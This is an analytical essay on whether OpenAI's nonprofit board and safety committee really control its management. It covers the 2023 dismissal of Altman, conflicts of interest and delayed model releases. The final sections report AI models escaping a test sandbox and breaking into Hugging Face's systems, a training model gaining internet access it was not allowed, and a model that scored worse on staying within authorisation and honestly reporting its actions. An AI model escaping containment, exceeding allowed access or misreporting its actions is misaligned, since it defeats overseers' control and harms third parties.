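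Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the summary suggests, because a complaint about honesty can also be about whether a safety check took place. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo to the outside directors had a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo, though he later acknowledged that he knew about it secondhand.

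Altman denied deceiving the board. He testified that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion, and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

### A costly override that lasted four days

The dismissal meets three of the four conditions for an override to be good evidence of board control. Management clearly disagreed with the board. Altman thought the decision was bad, and the executives around him fought it. The board made the decision itself, since there is no sign that an investor, regulator or court had asked for it. The dismissal also had severe consequences for the company, which Altman later said had come close to being destroyed.

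Murati and Shear each served as chief executive for only a few days before Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their board seats.

Because the stated reason for dismissing the chief executive was a lack of candor, the decision tested the directors' control over management more than the nonprofit's ability to put its mission ahead of profit. The mission mattered more once the dismissal was in trouble, when, by Sutskever's account, Toner argued that destroying the company could serve the mission. A director of an ordinary company would find that hard to argue. Most of the other directors may not have agreed with her, and the board did not act on the argument.

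### Was the power real?

One view is that the board had real power and used it badly. The dismissal took effect at once, and Altman initially accepted that the directors were entitled to dismiss him. No court overturned the decision, and OpenAI had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. The directors themselves decided to reverse the dismissal.

On this view, the reversal resulted from mistakes a more experienced board could have avoided. The directors chose an interim chief executive without making sure that she supported the dismissal. They gave the staff one vague sentence of explanation and did not prepare Microsoft. Their evidence came largely from one executive, and they didn't test it. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that nobody had asked what the board would do if they did. Even so, the directors kept some bargaining power.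 One of them kept a seat, they suggested one of the new members, and Altman remained off the board for more than three months while outside lawyers investigated.

The opposing view is that the board's control was nominal, because the company could not function without people who preferred Altman to the board. Microsoft had offered those people jobs, so they could carry out their threat to leave. The directors' legal authority did not help them once they had to choose between reinstating Altman and losing the staff. It's also unclear who could have replaced him, since the first interim chief executive wanted him back and Anthropic's chief executive did not take the job.

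This view also answers the criticism that the board prepared badly. The directors worked in secret partly because Sutskever believed Altman would stop them if he found out. Sutskever had waited a year for a board that could vote for a dismissal. A board that has to surprise its chief executive can't consult his deputies, warn investors or line up a successor, so some of the directors' mistakes may have resulted from the board's weakness.

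The two views are partly about different questions. On the evidence, this board didn't have real control over the choice of chief executive, though a better-prepared board with the same legal powers might have. The disagreement is about how much difference preparation would have made.

In the invented example of a board that loses a dispute with management, the loss lowered an observer's probability of real control from 50% to about 17%, assuming a board with real control would lose only 20% of such disputes. If poor preparation would have made even a board with real control lose half of them, the probability falls only to about 34%. Altman's return is evidence against real control in both cases, but much weaker evidence if the board's mistakes explain most of the outcome.

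Altman made a similar point in the 2024 podcast. He acknowledged that the board could legally fire him but added that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure" and said it made it harder for him to assure people that the board could simply fire him. He also maintained that he had been right to fight the decision.

Altman made the remark outside the trial, although it is sometimes linked to it. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip to the jury on 12 May 2026. Under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman then said that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. This is legally correct and doesn't contradict the earlier remark, which was about what the board could do in practice. The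 remark is fairly good evidence because it went against Altman's interests, since he heads a company that advertises its nonprofit control and has a strong incentive to say that the control works.

### How a dismissal would work now

The nonprofit board can no longer directly dismiss the chief executive, Altman. The company's board employs him, and under the reported bylaws, dismissing him requires the votes of two-thirds of the company directors who are not employees. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to vote for his dismissal.

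All eight of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board. Kolter and Christiano, the two nonprofit directors most distant from the company, cannot vote on who runs it.

If the company's board won't act, the nonprofit board can replace some of the company's directors. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four of the eight shared directors wanted Altman out. They would have six of eleven votes on the nonprofit's board, a simple majority, but only four of eight among the company's outside directors. If a simple majority is enough to remove company directors, they could remove two of the four who disagreed. That would leave four votes of six, exactly two-thirds, and the company's board could then dismiss Altman. They could also appoint replacements who shared their view.

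This route has obstacles that the 2023 board didn't face. It takes at least two decisions instead of one, and publicly removing the company's directors would warn management and investors that the chief executive's dismissal was coming. The nonprofit's directors would also be removing colleagues they serve with on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

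The new rule isn't stricter in every respect, because it doesn't count employees' votes. Under this rule, the three outsiders on the six-member board of November 2023 could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever, because they would have held all the votes that counted instead of half. Today's larger board makes agreement harder, but a dismissal backed by six outside directors would have broader support than the one four directors carried out in 2023. The directors would still need a successor whom the staff would accept, which no bylaw can provide.

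### Executives who have left since

There is no public record of either board dismissing a senior executive since November 2023. Many executives have left, but a departure is evidence of the board's control only if the board forced it. Removals by management don't qualify, because any chief executive can replace subordinates, whether the board approves or takes no interest.

| Who left | Position | When | Who decided, as far as is public |
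|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | He did |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Announced September 2024 | She did |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 2026 | Not known |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of mission alignment | 2026 | Not known |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams | 2026 | Not known |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | 2026 | Not known |
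| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Before the planned share offering | Not known |

Sutskever testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that Murati announced she was stepping down at the same time as two senior research leaders. Sutskever and Murati had both played a part in the events of November 2023, but neither departure looks like a board decision.

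The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists the four people who had worked on safety or ethics, and notes that Bakalar had been there for less than a year, but doesn't report whether they resigned or management asked them to go. Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, a Romanian report, describes Dresser's exit as one of several changes in leadership and also doesn't report whether it was voluntary. Disagreement inside the company might explain why several safety leaders left within a short time, but so might better offers elsewhere. Little can be inferred about the board without evidence that the directors wanted them to go or tried to keep them.

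If the safety committee had kept a head of safety whom Altman wanted to replace, it would have overridden management on a matter close to the mission. A board that removed another executive over the chief executive's objections would also have shown real control, at less risk than dismissing the chief executive himself. Outsiders might not learn of either, because companies often present a forced departure as a resignation.

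### What three years without a dismissal show

Boards rarely fire chief executives, even when their power to do so is undisputed. Finance researchers have generally estimated that large listed American companies force out around 2% to 4% of their chief executives each year. The estimate varies with the period studied and with how researchers classify departures that companies describe as voluntary.

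If the chance of a forced departure is 3% a year, the chance that a company goes three years without one is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%. At 2% it is 94%, and at 4% it is 88%. An outsider should therefore expect to see no dismissal in three years from an ordinary board with ordinary powers. At the 3% rate, the chance of seeing no dismissal would take about 23 years to fall to one-half.

A board too weak ever to dismiss a chief executive would always go three years without a dismissal. The likelihood ratio is 0.91 to 1, so three such years would lower a 50% estimate that the board has real control to about 48%.

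OpenAI differs from an average company in ways that could make dismissal either less or more likely. Boards are less likely to dismiss a chief executive when the business is doing well, and OpenAI has grown enormously since 2023. The directors also declared their full confidence in Altman after seeing WilmerHale's findings, so they may have wanted him to stay. On the other hand, few chief executives have had a former chief scientist, a former chief technology officer and two former directors question their honesty under oath. If that raised the chance of dismissal by a board with real control to 10% a year, the probability of three years without a dismissal would still be about 73%, and the same observer would end with a probability of about 42% that the board has real control.

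## Overruling a commercial decision

A board can also control a company by refusing some of management's proposals. The test is whether the nonprofit board has, at some cost to the company, stopped or changed a deal, product or corporate structure that management wanted. If OpenAI's directors turned down a profitable contract because it conflicted with the mission, that would reveal more about the nonprofit structure than dismissing Altman for a lack of candor did.

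Refusals are harder to observe than dismissals. Companies announce the deals they sign and rarely mention the ones their directors rejected.

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board could overrule any commercial decision, but since then it has had no direct say over most contracts and products. All of the company's directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, so the test in later cases is whether those directors overruled management.

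### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have held shares and done charitable work. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) quotes Altman's letter to employees, in which he attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the offices of both attorneys general. Altman and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had made the decision.

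It isn't clear that the board and management ever disagreed. OpenAI had presented the December plan as one its board was considering, and no director publicly opposed it. There is also no public sign that Altman resisted the change in May. The published statements describe the board and management moving together, first toward the plan and then away from it.

The outside pressure is easier to document. Both attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring plan, and former employees and other charities had petitioned them to block it. In the week before the announcement, a federal judge had allowed part of Musk's lawsuit to proceed to trial. Either attorney general could have gone to court, so even a board that did not care about the mission would have had good reason to retreat.

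The board could instead have fought the attorneys general or proposed a larger payment to the nonprofit in place of control. In a letter to the two attorneys general later that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) took the change as a sign that the nonprofit board was "open minded and responsive to external concerns". This is a notable concession from critics, but a board can respond to regulators without being able to overrule its own management.

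OpenAI committed itself to little in May, according to the same letter. The only publicly stated difference between the old plan and the new one was that the nonprofit would have some form of control, which OpenAI had not defined. According to press reports cited in the letter, OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit's board could fire the company's directors or executives. If the board had forced the change on an unwilling management, it would probably have wanted to settle that point early.

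The change appears to have done the company little financial harm. Altman said a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily, but that the new structure was more than adequate for OpenAI's fundraising. He still expected a large investment from the Japanese technology group SoftBank. The new plan also benefited investors by removing the cap on their profits. Under the old structure, profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit.

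### What the attorneys general added

The dates help separate the board's decisions from the regulators' demands. By May 2025, OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would control the company, choose its directors and hold a large stake, and that the company would share the nonprofit's mission. It had not said that the company's directors would have to put the mission first. The rule that the directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions came with the restructuring agreements in October, after months of talks with the attorneys general.

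Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in those agreements, credits the attorneys general with securing them, and considers the safety rule the most important. The requirements for an annual public report and for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board also appear to have come from the regulators. But some of the 20, including the nonprofit's right to choose directors, restate what OpenAI had already announced. The safety committee had held the power to delay releases since September 2024, and the agreements made that power a commitment to the two states.

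In 2025 the nonprofit board still had direct authority over the business and could have written a similar safety rule into the new company's charter without being asked. OpenAI had published few details by May, so the board may have intended to do this. On the public record, though, the strongest new protections first appeared in agreements with regulators.

The board also had to decide how much of the company the nonprofit should receive. A board that controlled management might be expected to bargain hard on the nonprofit's behalf. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value both in the 2025 recapitalization and when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's witness John Coates, a Harvard law professor, disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and said that Schizer had offered some of his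 opinions without quantitative analysis (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The court dismissed the case without deciding who was right.

Another of OpenAI's experts, the tax lawyer Daniel Hemel, looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. He said that in most of the cases he examined, the nonprofit had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI's structure is abnormal, but it doesn't help much in predicting who would win a dispute between the nonprofit and the company, since a charity that owns a candy company may never have such a dispute.

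The change of plan is therefore weak evidence of real control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under this much legal pressure a board with real control had a 90% chance of keeping the nonprofit in charge, and a company whose board had only nominal control had a 75% chance of doing the same. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which would raise a 50% estimate of real control to about 55%. The ratio would be much higher if board minutes showed that the directors wanted to keep control before the attorneys general objected, and that Altman argued against them.

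### Musk's bid for the nonprofit

On Monday 10 February 2025, three months before that reversal, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit's assets. Altman turned the offer down the same day on Musk's social network, X, and offered to buy the network for a tenth of the price, Clark and Metz (2025) reported. The board formally rejected the bid that Friday in a statement Taylor issued on its behalf (Fortune (2025)).

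Taylor gave the board's reasons at the trial in May 2026. He said the offer had surprised him, because Musk was suing to defend OpenAI's nonprofit purpose while asking to buy the nonprofit for a group of for-profit investors (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). According to Lopatto's (2026) summary of his testimony in The Verge, the directors also didn't think it appropriate for one person to control the mission.

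The decision to reject the bid was important, it was the board's to make, and it lasted. But it didn't overrule management, which also wanted to refuse. Altman had dismissed the offer four days before the board did, so a board that followed his lead would have given the same answer. The bid would have tested the board's control if the directors had stopped Altman from selling, or if he had tried to stop them from negotiating.

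The refusal also turned out not to be expensive for the nonprofit. Eight months later, its 26% stake alone was worth about $130 billion by OpenAI's figures, and the nonprofit still chose the company's directors.

The bid may have made nonprofit control more attractive to management. A week after the offer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights in the restructured company, which could help fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cited that report in its letter and noted that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. If Altman preferred a friendly nonprofit to a hostile buyer, he had his own reason to accept the change of plan in May, and the board is less likely to have forced him to accept it.

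### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI changed another decision a year later, this time within days. On 27 February 2026, it agreed with the Pentagon to deploy its AI systems in classified environments. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had been breaking down over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that OpenAI's contract would prevent mass surveillance of Americans.

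By the following Monday, the two sides had agreed to change the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman himself approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework it. The original contract restricted the use of "private information", a term that would not have covered location and browsing data bought from commercial brokers. The new language covers purchased data and bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services unless the contract was changed again. Fortune (2026) quotes a memo in which he told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

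From outside, this looks like the result of a board override, because management signed a contract and then had to accept tighter terms. But the published accounts attribute the change to public criticism and Altman's response, and don't mention the board. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. It kept the contract, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the deal had never been about mass surveillance.

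It is not publicly known whether the safety committee saw the contract before or after Altman agreed to it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the contract and had any influence on it. The public would have seen the same events whether the committee approved the first version, never saw it, or privately told Altman to fix it.

The committee could have insisted on its own terms if a contract for military use of AI counts as a safety or security matter, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that phrase. Management itself thought it had rushed the contract, so directors with outside jobs would have had little time to study it. This is a mild reason to doubt that the committee examined the deal closely.

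### Altman's proposal to invest in Helion

Deals that would benefit the chief executive personally are a better test, because his interests can conflict with the company's. A board that can't refuse such deals probably can't refuse others. Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, but he has invested in hundreds of startups. Financial disclosures in Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman's stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

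The most informative case is Helion Energy, a startup trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026 and owns roughly a third of it. Jin and Clark reported in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) that he asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion when the company was behind on its technical promises and running short of cash.

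Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a round that would value Helion at around $35 billion, according to *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), the Indian magazine Business Today's account of the Journal's reporting. A funding round announced in January 2025 had valued Helion at $5.4 billion. Altman's stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, and the new valuation would have raised it to roughly $10 billion on paper.

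OpenAI declined to invest, but neither account says who decided. It could have been the directors, a board committee or the company's finance staff, or Altman could have withdrawn the proposal when he saw it was unpopular. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

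There is some reason to think the directors were involved. Altman had recused himself from the formal decision, but the employees still involved reported to him directly or indirectly. They would have found it easier to reject their chief executive's proposal if they expected the board to support them. But the investment was unattractive, and managers might have rejected it without the board's support. OpenAI had recently told employees to cut back on side projects, and a half-billion-dollar investment in a struggling fusion company was an obvious candidate.

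Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposal like this would fail with probability 0.70 if the board had real control and 0.40 if its control were nominal. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.75, and the proposal's failure would raise a 50% estimate of real control to about 64%. The ratio would be much higher if records showed that the directors voted the investment down while Altman was still pressing for it. Even then, the vote would mainly show that the directors controlled management. Any competent board might refuse to buy into its chief executive's own company at six times the previous price, and the refusal saved OpenAI money.

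Altman still gained something, because OpenAI signed a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of electricity from Helion by 2035. Helion has cited that contract in talks with other investors. By April 2026, Helion was seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, less than half the valuation Altman had proposed but almost three times the 2025 figure.

### What recusal covered

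OpenAI's main answer to the criticism has been that Altman steps aside. When he left Helion's board in March 2026, he said he would recuse himself from any negotiations between Helion and OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He had also stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear reactor company, in April 2025 to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

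When Musk's lawyer asked Altman at the trial what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". A recusal limited to those steps leaves him free to suggest a deal and argue for it beforehand. It isn't clear whether the board required him to step aside or he offered to. Altman also said OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion, and that he wasn't familiar with the details of the agreement signed in March.

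Altman held a large personal stake in the social media company Reddit when he helped negotiate a $200 million agreement for OpenAI to use Reddit's data. He testified that the deal came out of mediation after a legal threat, and that the board had asked him to participate because he knew the most about the matter. If so, the directors knew about the conflict and decided that his knowledge mattered more than keeping him out of the negotiations. That may have been sensible, but it shows the board relying on management for information, which is one way a board can lose real authority while keeping its formal authority.

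Altman also suggested in mid-2025 that OpenAI buy or take a controlling stake in Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had invested. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active, but it is unclear from the reports who ended them. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped found. He sits on its board but holds no equity.

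### Cerebras, Sierra and the directors' own interests

The largest of these contracts is with the AI chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion deal when Cerebras's annual revenue was about $510 million, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). In return, OpenAI could receive about 10% of Cerebras. It had already gained access to a sixth of that stake by agreeing to lend Cerebras $1 billion. Cerebras's investor disclosures list Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as investors, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026).

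Unlike in the Helion conflict, OpenAI itself gains when Cerebras becomes more valuable. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI's windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion. A deal that enriches Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo may therefore also be good for OpenAI. Judging whether it was fair would require comparing what OpenAI paid for the chips with what other suppliers would have charged.

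The contract is a poor test of the board's control. No published account describes an objection from the board or a change in the terms at its request, or reports whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the decision. D'Angelo's investment matters more here than Brockman's because D'Angelo is one of the people supposed to oversee management.

Taylor has a similar problem. He chairs both boards and is chief executive of Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, describes as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". David Vélez and Robin Vince, the directors who joined in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. A director whose own business depends on OpenAI has more to lose from a long fight with its management. These directors would not necessarily side with Altman in a dispute, since a customer may well want a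 supplier to be careful.

OpenAI has published little about how it handles such conflicts. After Altman's return in 2023, the new board said it had created an audit committee to review the interests of directors and officers, and it strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy without disclosing the details. In May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee and all documents about it and OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015. James Comer, the House committee's chairman, cited the Journal's account of the Helion proposal. Six Republican state attorneys general also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported.

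Taylor responded to the Journal's article by calling Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. In his published remarks, he didn't say whether the board had ever refused one of Altman's deals. A documented refusal would answer much of the criticism, although OpenAI might keep one private, for example to protect a supplier or avoid embarrassment before a share offering.

### Sora and other product cuts

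OpenAI also dropped or scaled back some products in 2026, including Sora, its app for generating video. Altman had championed the app, so the board could in principle have overruled him by closing it. Jin and Clark report that OpenAI had rolled it back but don't say who decided. The reported circumstances suggest an ordinary change of business strategy. Fidji Simo, the top product executive, had told staff to treat Anthropic's success as a warning and to concentrate on products for professional and business users. Without evidence that the directors intervened, the decision to cut Sora doesn't show whether they control management.

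The table compares the candidates.

| Decision | What management wanted | Who caused the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping nonprofit control, May 2025 | To end it, at least at first | The board, under pressure from two attorneys general | Weak evidence of real control |
| Rejecting Musk's bid, February 2025 | To reject it | The board | Not an override, because both sides agreed |
| Tightening the Pentagon contract, March 2026 | The original terms, then tighter ones | Altman, after public criticism | No sign of an override |
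| Declining to invest in Helion, 2026 | Altman wanted to invest | Not known | Possible override, at no known cost to OpenAI |
| Doing business with Cerebras and Sierra | The deals, as far as is public | No known objection from the board | No sign of an override |
| Closing Sora, 2026 | Not known | Not known | No evidence either way |

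## Delaying or stopping a model release

The nonprofit's most direct power over OpenAI's products is its safety committee's right to halt a release. AI companies compete to have the best model on the market, so a delay can lose them customers, which gives management a reason to resist it. The test is whether the committee has ever made the company hold back a model that management was ready to release.

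A delay is evidence of the nonprofit's control only if the board or its committee caused it. Companies also postpone models because the software isn't finished, they are short of computing power, or their own staff find a fault.

Outsiders often can't tell that a release has been delayed, because companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance. If the committee had held back a model for a month in early 2025, the public would have noticed nothing unusual. When a delay does become public, the company usually announces it, regardless of who made the decision.

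### Missed reviews in 2022 and 2023

Before the safety committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint staff group, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed major models before release. It was not part of the nonprofit's board.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the model had passed a required review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used an OpenAI model there, then acknowledged it. According to a 2025 account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed review only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

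Microsoft ran the test, and the directors had made no demand, so management did not defy the board. But the episode shows that control over releases has to extend to partners that hold their own copies of a model.

The second episode concerns a new model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. In Murati's disputed account, Altman told her that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety review. Harrison Dupré reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever knew of the episode only secondhand, so the accusation depends largely on Murati's word.

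Even if Murati is right, the dispute was between two executives over an internal procedure. There is no sign that anyone asked the nonprofit's board whether the model could be released. Both episodes are evidence that the board lacked information in those years, but they don't show what would have happened if it had tried to stop a release.

### Zico Kolter's testimony

The best direct evidence is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript, in which Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

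Kolter had been much more guarded six months earlier. In an interview shortly after the restructuring, he said that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the new commitments could be a "really big deal" or just "words on paper".

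Kolter's testimony rules out the most skeptical reading of those commitments, that the committee never used its authority. He spoke under oath about events he knew firsthand, and he gave a specific number. His answer suited OpenAI, a defendant in the case, but no public evidence contradicts it.

In his published remarks, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say when the committee made its two requests, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. He also doesn't say whether management had wanted to release the models on schedule. His silence in November 2025 doesn't show whether the committee had made the requests by then, since he would presumably have given the same answer either way.

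The testimony clearly supports the condition that the committee caused the delays. It doesn't establish the other three conditions for a good override: that management disagreed, that the delays significantly harmed the company, and that they lasted until someone had fixed the problem. The lack of pushback might mean that management accepted the committee's authority, or only that it had little to lose by waiting.

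Kolter's wording also leaves some doubt. The restructuring agreements let the committee *require* safeguards, but in both the interview and the testimony he spoke of *requesting* delays. He may simply have been describing an order politely. But if management could have refused, the committee had only influence rather than control.

His remark about information requests suggests that in practice OpenAI doesn't release a major model until the committee has reviewed it, whether or not the unpublished contract requires this. Otherwise, a request for more data would not normally delay a model. The remark also suggests that the committee does not simply approve what management gives it. Asking for missing data is one way for a board to gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

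Suppose the committee reviewed 20 major releases between September 2024, when Kolter became chair, and his testimony. Two formal requests would then be a rate of 10%. In the earlier invented example, the board overruled management in only 5.4% of decisions, even though it got its way whenever it knew the facts. But the two rates are comparable only if management objected to Kolter's requests, and it isn't known whether it did.

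The testimony should modestly raise an observer's estimate of the probability that control is real. Suppose a committee with real control had an 80% chance of formally requesting at least one delay in that time and getting it without resistance, and a committee with nominal control had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, which would raise a 50% estimate to about 62%. Records showing that management had argued for an important launch and lost would be much stronger evidence. If such records were ten times as likely under real control, they would raise the same 50% estimate to about 91%.

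### The open-weight model of July 2025

One publicly known delay happened during the period Kolter described. On 11 July 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was postponing its first open-weight model in years, one that anyone could download and run. He said the company needed time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

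This could be one of the committee's two formal requests. The stated reason fits, and a safety committee would want to closely examine a model that can't be recalled. But Altman's post didn't mention the committee, and careful managers might have made the same decision on their own. Altman had already postponed the model once, in June, when he attributed the delay to an unexpected research result.

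Even if the committee asked for the delay, the delay would be a fairly weak test. OpenAI planned to give the model away, so waiting three weeks cost it little revenue. Management would have had much more reason to resist delaying a model for paying ChatGPT customers.

### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

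OpenAI reacted by slowing its research. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

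OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a new model not involved in the incident, for a separate reason. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

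On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and now considered Astra's safeguards strong enough for release. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by late September. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks the release was delayed.

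Neither the August nor the September statement mentions the safety committee. The company's own policy also largely explains the slowdown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. Once staff concluded that Astra might be at that level, the policy required stricter controls whether or not the committee acted. The committee would have mattered if management had wanted to ignore the policy, or if the directors had insisted on waiting longer than it required.

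OpenAI paused training again in the fall. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and an employee began checking it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

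A committee of part-time directors can't make decisions like these quickly enough. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. The committee could still require such a rule, check whether staff follow it and decide when training may resume. It isn't known whether the committee did any of these things in September.

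### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other how it reported its own actions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

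Of all the public delays, this one looks most like something a strong safety committee would do. It stopped a finished or nearly finished product for reasons close to the nonprofit's mission. It also came at a bad time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

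The setback to OpenAI was limited, however, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same underlying model. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so OpenAI went without a new Astra model for perhaps a month longer than planned. The decision worked as a safety measure if GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed.

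Jackson described the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government had told OpenAI to make it. He argued that no private company should decide alone whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release. In his article, he treats OpenAI as a single decision-maker and doesn't mention the nonprofit's committee, even though it exists partly to address this kind of concern.

There is no public sign that management wanted to release GPT-6.1 and was overruled. The company's head of safety systems gave the explanation, and the announcement would have been the same under the ordinary process, in which staff make a recommendation and Altman or his delegate decides. But the committee may have forced the decision and left the company to explain it.

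The table lists the public delays and pauses.

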